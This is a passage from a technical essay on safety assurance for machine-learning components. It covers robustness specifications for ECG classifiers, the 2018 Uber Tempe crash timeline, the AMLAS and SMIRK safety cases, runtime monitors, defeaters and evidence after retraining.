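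*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tested image classifiers on natural changes in data, using newly collected pictures and video frames. Accuracy on the ordinary test set predicted accuracy on the new data well, and most methods designed to improve robustness gave little or no improvement beyond that prediction. On this evidence, a developer would learn more about performance at a new site from ordinary test accuracy than from a robustness score.

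*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reported that adversarial training may even increase a network's reliance on spurious features, which accompany the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. The hospital hum described earlier is such a feature. During adversarial training, changes of up to 0.01 millivolts could hide a faint sign of disease but leave a hum of 0.05 millivolts easy to detect. The network would then learn to rely more on the hum, making it more robust on recordings from that hospital but less accurate everywhere else.

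*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) works out how adversarial perturbations affect a linear classifier's reliance on a spurious feature when the data have one genuine and one spurious feature. If the spurious feature matches the label only moderately often, perturbations with a limit on the change to each input number can reduce that reliance. If it matches nearly always, they help only when the genuine feature is easier to learn. Experiments on synthetic data agreed with the theory. In practice, a developer who doesn't know about the spurious feature cannot tell which case applies.

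Nearly all this evidence comes from images or synthetic data. *TRACE* offers a little evidence from ECGs. On two of its three ECG datasets, its network did better than ECGFounder, a large pretrained model, under added random noise, but ECGFounder did better under slow drift. Ranking the two by their resistance to noise would therefore have given the wrong order for drift.

### Specifications for shifts, drift and missing samples

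Verification researchers can reply that they don't have to use a ball of small perturbations around an input. Bound propagation needs an input region that a formula can describe, and engineers can write formulas for many real disturbances, such as shifts and rotations. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 counts a module's ability to handle shifted or rotated inputs as one aspect of corruption robustness.

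Checking time shifts may not require a verifier. At 250 samples per second, there are only 11 whole-sample shifts of up to 20 milliseconds in either direction, including no shift. Running the network on all 11 proves the claim for that recording. A shift of a fraction $\alpha$ of a sample can be approximated by $(1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\,x_{t-1}$, which leaves the verifier with one unknown instead of 2,500.

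Slow drift at a known frequency $\nu$ needs two unknown numbers, $u$ and $v$:

$$x'_t = x_t + u \sin(2\pi\nu\tau_t) + v \cos(2\pi\nu\tau_t), \qquad |u|, |v| \leq A$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the time of sample $t$, and $A$ limits the size of the drift. The lower bound on the margin given earlier then becomes

$$m(x') \geq c + \sum_t a_t x_t - A\left(\left|\sum_t a_t \sin(2\pi\nu\tau_t)\right| + \left|\sum_t a_t \cos(2\pi\nu\tau_t)\right|\right)$$

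where the verifier recomputes $c$ and the coefficients $a_t$ for the new region. The gain can be very large. Suppose the 2,500 coefficients alternate between 0.01 and −0.01. A ball with a limit of 0.5 millivolts subtracts $0.5 \times 2500 \times 0.01 = 12.5$ from the margin, which would defeat almost any proof. Drift of the same size subtracts next to nothing, because neighbouring terms cancel. A network that ignores slow changes could therefore earn a certificate for realistic drift even though a ball of that size would be hopeless.

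Missing samples are also manageable in simple cases. If a loose contact replaces 100 milliseconds of the trace with zeros, a computer can try all 2,476 positions where the gap could start. Two such gaps have about 3 million possible arrangements, and combining them with shifts and drift multiplies the number of cases again.

An engineer who models the sensor itself can be more precise still. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, did this for a convolutional network at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The network reads signals from two radiation monitors while operators rotate a crystal that steers stray particles out of the beam. Electronic noise affects each monitor separately, but fluctuations in the beam affect both together, so the permitted disturbance of channel $c$ at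 time $t$ has two parts:

$$\delta_{t,c} = \varepsilon^{\text{com}}_c\,\delta^{\text{com}}_t + \varepsilon^{\text{ind}}_c\,\delta^{\text{ind}}_{t,c}$$

The $\delta$ terms on the right lie between −1 and 1, and the $\varepsilon$ terms limit the size of the common and independent parts on each monitor. Breathing could be treated the same way in a multi-lead ECG.

Fink and colleagues also took account of preprocessing. Before classification, the software rescales each window of the signal to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attack that adds 0.1 to every rescaled value produces an average of 0.1, which no real signal could have after rescaling. They found that ignoring such constraints can lead to badly wrong estimates of robustness. Training on realistic attacks raised accuracy under attack by up to 18.6% without reducing accuracy on undisturbed signals. Some attacks also caused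 errors that lasted across several overlapping windows. Such errors could suppress the alarm in a heart monitor that raises one only after several windows agree.

### What verifiers have certified so far

Fink and colleagues searched for counterexamples and left formal proof for later. Their rescaling step divides by a number that depends on the disturbance, and verifiers need special approximations to handle that. Ryou and colleagues included preprocessing in their proofs for speech, but their input region was a ball around the recorded sound. A certificate for drift must also cover changes to every frame at once, as Zhang and colleagues' verifier does.

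Certificates for structured changes are further advanced for pictures. In *TSS* (2021), Linyi Li and colleagues adapted randomised smoothing to specific transformations and certified correct answers on 30.4% of ImageNet test pictures for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for going beyond simple formulas by training a separate network to imitate natural changes such as different lighting or weather. Any proof then depends on how faithfully that network imitates them.

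This reply answers much of the objection about sensors and timing, but it does not cover new patients, because no formula with a few parameters can capture how ECGs differ between people or how patient populations differ between hospitals.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Researchers could measure how much ordinary variation a certified region contains. They would record the same heartbeats from one patient on two recorders with separate electrodes, then count how often the second trace falls inside the region certified around the first. For a ball of radius 0.01 millivolts, the share of traces that fall inside would probably be close to zero. For a region that allows shifts, drift and muscle noise together, the share might be high enough to make the certificate useful, provided that the network can still be proved robust across that region.

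Testing whether robustness scores predict performance at new sites requires comparing many networks. Researchers would train ECG classifiers with similar accuracy but different certified radii, freeze them, and test them at hospitals that supplied no training data. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* distinguishes external validation, which uses independent data that may be old, from prospective validation, which uses recordings collected after the protocol is settled. A convincing study would include both. The post-release monitoring that the FDA recommends could supply some of the recordings.

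Few existing results can substitute for such a study. *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology* finds that few cardiovascular studies offer robustness guarantees or test their models under attack. Researchers would need about 29 networks to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between certified radius and accuracy at the new hospitals, and about 85 networks for a correlation of 0.3. Dong, Liu and colleagues produced 100 image classifiers for their study of coverage, so producing enough networks should be feasible. Verifying long ECGs and collecting labelled recordings from several hospitals would take far more effort.

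## Whether evidence about a network carries over to the whole system

A network is usually part of a larger system, in which other software combines its outputs over time, interprets them and controls the brakes or the alarm. Engineers disagree about how much of a safety argument can rest on measurements of the network itself. Some derive a required error rate for the network from the hazard they want to prevent, then measure whether the network meets that requirement. Others assume that the network will sometimes fail in ways nobody measured, and rely on monitors, backup controllers and people to stop those failures from causing harm.

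### The Tempe crash in seconds

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, described earlier, gives some support to both positions. According to the NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, the test car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second) at night, with one operator on board. The woman with the bicycle was crossing 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car detected her by radar and then by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its records give this sequence:

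| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
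| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a typical goal for its type, such as following the lane. It lost those positions whenever it changed the object's label. A single position gives no velocity, so the software usually treated the woman as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to build up a short history, the software assumed she would follow the lane like a car or a cyclist.

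Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, a car at this speed needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds without braking. A correct forecast at any time in the first 3.5 seconds after detection would therefore have left enough room to stop. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

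Robustness figures for individual frames would not have exposed this fault. A verifier might correctly prove that no small disturbance changes the label "vehicle" in one frame or the label "other" in the next, and the software would still discard the track between the two frames. A network that always gave the label "other" would be stable, but Uber's software assigned no goal to objects with that label and treated them as stationary.

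A measure of stability over a whole track would have been more useful. Suppose a classifier processes ten frames per second and has a 99% chance of keeping its label from one frame to the next. If the changes are independent, it has only a 57% chance of keeping the same label for 5.6 seconds. The network's quality did matter in Tempe, because the software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk if it consistently labelled them a pedestrian. But a tester would not have known to measure that consistency without knowing the tracking rule.

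About 50,000 trips by Uber's cars on that route had not revealed the problem either, but the number of trips does not show how often the cars met someone crossing there at night.

### From a hazard to a requirement on the network

The airport sign detector described earlier shows how engineers can turn a hazard into a requirement on a network. Pai starts from a fault tree that allows the detector to miss signs on 4 in 10,000 flights. An aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, so he halves this figure to get the target already mentioned, 2 in 10,000.

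The detector must recognise the sign early enough for the aircraft to stop. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow it by 6 metres per second squared. Detection has to begin at 85 metres, and reaction and braking use about 66 of those. The aircraft covers the remaining 19 metres in about 1.2 seconds, which is the time the network has to examine its 12 images.

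The software confirms a sign after six detections, so seven misses mean failure. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, the probability of failure is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This reaches the target of 2 in 10,000 when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. A rule that needed only five detections would allow a miss rate of about 0.177, but it would also confirm more signs that are not there. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

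The margin also determines how many images the test needs. Pai wants the measured miss rate to be within 0.012 of the true rate, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. This requires 26,393 independent images using a bound that makes no assumption about the data's distribution, or about 6,800 using an approximation based on the normal distribution.

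Pai accepts that successive images of the same sign are not independent. In the earlier example of dirt on the lens, the network missed 10% of images, which meets this requirement, but the detector failed on 1 approach in 10, 500 times the target. Testers therefore have to count failed approaches as well as missed images. Pai likewise says the independence assumption may be used to set the requirements but not to verify them.

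Pai has not yet derived a robustness requirement. He argues that a network's fragility usually reflects an incomplete description of its operating conditions, and proposes splitting the permitted error into two parts:

$$R = R^{(r)} + R^{(g)}$$

Here $R^{(r)}$ covers failures caused by a lack of robustness and $R^{(g)}$ covers other failures on new inputs. A developer might allow 0.02 for $R^{(r)}$ and 0.08 for $R^{(g)}$. To check the 0.02, the developer would need to know how often abnormal inputs occur and cause failures, which a certified radius does not provide.

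### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) extends this reasoning to the whole development process. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage produces a written argument for the safety case, and developers can have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* notes that AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness. The last column of the table below applies the stages to a pedestrian detector.

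| Stage | Work | Robustness evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Derive the component's safety requirements from the system's hazards, design and surroundings | Conditions, such as low sun, in which a missed pedestrian could cause a crash |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements on the model | Error limits for each condition |
| 3. Data | Collect separate data for development, internal testing and verification | Enough examples of each condition |
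| 4. Learning | Train the model and check it on the internal test data | Early results for each condition |
| 5. Verification | Test on data that had no influence on training, or use formal proof | Test results or proofs that the model stays within the limits |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model and test the complete system | Evidence that the car still brakes in time |

Hawkins and colleagues give an example of the step from stage 1 to stage 2. The system-level requirement is that a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the position of pedestrians on or near the crossing. The matching requirement for the model is that the boxes it draws around people must be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

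That requirement would not have covered the woman in Tempe, who was not near a crossing. AMLAS assumes that the requirements it receives from the system's safety process are correct, and leaves the wider safety case to justify them. A developer could therefore complete all six stages properly and still build a car whose safety requirements omit pedestrians away from crossings.

Under AMLAS, engineers may also place lighter requirements on a network if a conventional backup or a person can catch its errors. They have to account for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

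### The SMIRK safety case

The most complete public example of AMLAS is the safety case for SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes automatically for pedestrians in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the case in full. The case needed 34 pieces of evidence even though it covered only very narrow operating conditions.

Borg and colleagues relied on testing because they considered it much more mature than formal proof for this kind of network. They tested the braking system as well as the network, citing earlier findings that many safety violations do not show up in tests of the network alone.

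They also describe careful design, greater robustness and error detection during use as three general strategies for safe machine learning. SMIRK's argument starts from careful design and adds a runtime monitor that checks for images unlike the training data. So even this safety case, which is built around the network, depends partly on containment.

The developer must still choose a safe response to images the monitor flags as unfamiliar, because braking for every one could cause a rear-end collision and ignoring one could mean hitting a pedestrian. To support a robustness claim, the developer needs to know how often the monitor rejects good images, how often it accepts images on which the network fails, and what the car does in each case.

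Borg and colleagues claim to have sufficient evidence for the network within SMIRK, but that evidence comes from a simulator. They warn that synthetic data are especially limited for scenes without pedestrians, because a simulator contains far fewer kinds of clutter than a street. They also do not cover deliberate attacks.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) cites an assurance study of the trajectory predictor in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. The predictor is a closer match to the sequence models discussed here than SMIRK's network, which examines one image at a time.

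### The case for containment

Advocates of containment argue that a simple safeguard is easier to verify than a large network. For example, a conventional program can check that a forecast path is physically possible, and a separate controller can stop the car if it is not. The safety argument then depends mainly on the safeguard, so a developer can improve the network without proving everything about it.

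The Volvo in Tempe had such a safeguard, its factory-fitted emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations for the NTSB, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the benefit. But Uber had set the system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

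Uber's own safeguards also failed. When the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second without warning the operator, because Uber was worried about violent manoeuvres after false alarms. It then sounded an alert, 0.2 seconds before impact, and planned only gentle slowing, because its rules did not allow full braking just to make a crash less severe.

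The operator was the last safeguard. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, where she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It called such distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. Human takeover is therefore least reliable where the automation usually works well, because the person has little reason to stay alert.

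### Measuring a runtime monitor

A monitor can also track the surroundings. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes one for automated valet parking. It combines uncertainty about the data and the model with live measurements of conditions such as fog, light and speed into a score for how likely the object detector is to work correctly. The car could slow down or stop when the score falls.

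Monitors need checking too. In the paper's example of operating limits learned from simulations, two of the printed rules conflict. For the same light and fog, one prohibits all speeds above 43.79 km/h, while the other permits speeds above 56.64 km/h if rain does not exceed 1.84 cm per hour.

There is little evidence from actual use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how developers monitor and govern machine learning after release. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic use or over long periods. An assessor should therefore hesitate to credit a monitor with a large reduction in risk unless its developer has measured detection and false alarms under operating conditions.

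Even a good overall detection rate can mislead if the monitor fails on the same inputs as the network. The following rates are invented:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Network misses hazard | Monitor gives no warning | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 0.99 | 0.0005 | 0.04 | 0.00002 |
| Low sun | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.00040 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.0010 | 0.048 | 0.00042 |

The network misses about 1 hazard in 1,000, and the monitor fails to warn of about 1 in 21. Both fail together about once in 2,400 encounters because low sun impairs both. That is almost nine times as often as the once in 21,000 expected if their failures were independent. If the monitor used radar and missed only 4% of hazards in low sun, as in other conditions, both would fail about once in 25,000 encounters. A monitor trained on the same recordings as the network is likely to share some of its weaknesses.

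False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose a network makes 100 errors in 100,000 encounters, and its monitor warns of 95% of them but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other encounters. The monitor then gives 95 useful warnings and 999 false ones. An operator who finds that 91% of alarms are false may stop responding, and a manufacturer may add a delay, as Uber did.

### Confirmation bias and defeaters

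An assurance case can fail because its developers look only for evidence that supports it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that engineers sometimes draw safety case diagrams to document decisions they have already made. A tidy diagram shows how claims fit together but does little to help readers judge whether the evidence is good enough.

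One response is to record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, requires developers to look for defeaters and answer them or openly accept them as remaining risks. For the Uber car, the claim "the software predicts where people will walk" had at least two defeaters, "unless they cross away from a crosswalk" and "unless their label keeps changing". Both followed from the software's design rules, so a reviewer could have found them before the accident.

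Developers often record defeaters badly. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers to compile 16 criteria for documenting them, and turns these into a standard card. The card records who raised the objection and why, which version and component it affects, how the developers responded and what risk remains. It also states what should trigger a new review. Rejected objections stay on record so that a later reviewer can check whether the reason for rejecting them still holds.

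Gohar and colleagues tried the cards in two case studies and left wider user trials for later. Chen and colleagues still list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the weaknesses of Assurance 2.0. A developer can fill in a card with weak objections and answer them all, so the cards will probably work best when people outside the project supply some of the objections.

### What retraining does to the evidence

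After a network is retrained, existing proofs and failure-free demands apply only to the old version. Testers have to measure coverage again, and monitors that use the network's internal outputs, such as surprise scores, need new thresholds. The hazard analysis, the requirements and the labelled recordings remain useful if the intended use has not changed.

Developers of classifiers can carry over some statistical evidence by running both versions on the same new recordings. If the old version errs on a share $\lambda_{\text{old}}$ of inputs and the two versions disagree on a share $d$, the new error rate satisfies

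$$\lambda_{\text{new}} \leq \lambda_{\text{old}} + d$$

because wherever the versions agree, the new one errs only if the old one does. Measuring $d$ requires no diagnoses. Suppose two versions of an ECG classifier disagree on 300 of 30,000 recordings. The bound then allows the error rate to rise by one percentage point, which is too loose for a strict target. But if cardiologists read those 300 and find the old version wrong on 240 and the new one wrong on 60, the error rate on these recordings has fallen by 0.6 percentage points. The developer should still examine the 60 new errors, since they may include dangerous rhythms that the old version detected.

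Evidence can also stop applying when the weights stay the same, because of the distribution shift discussed earlier. Nirujan and colleagues point out that ordinary measures of the computer's health, such as processor and memory use, may remain normal while accuracy falls. Changes to other software can also invalidate evidence. After the crash, Uber altered its software to keep an object's history when the label changed. Any proof about the classifier would still hold, but the car would respond differently to the same labels, so the complete system would need retesting.

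Lee and colleagues warn that a company building on another firm's language model may receive updates without notice, so it cannot assume that the version it assessed is still in use. A heart monitor or sonar set with a fixed onboard network does not have this problem.

### Experiments that would settle the dispute

Researchers could test whether measurements of a network predict the safety of the system around it. They would measure the accuracy, certified radius and stability over whole tracks of 30 or more trajectory predictors, and install each predictor in the same simulated car. They would run every car through the same encounters and count collisions. If one of these measures reliably ranked the cars by number of collisions, even after the researchers changed the tracking and braking software, developers would have good reason to rely on it. If the ranking changed with the software,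 developers would have to gather evidence about the network again for each system.

To test containment, testers would need to collect cases from realistic use in which the network erred and count how often the monitor also failed. With 100 such cases, they could distinguish a monitor that misses 5 from one that misses 40, since the 95% confidence intervals for their miss rates would be about 2% to 11% and 31% to 50%. A network that errs once in 1,000 encounters would need about 100,000 encounters to produce them. Testers would also have to record whether the fallback acted in time, because a warning 0.2 seconds before impact would count as a detection but not prevent a crash.
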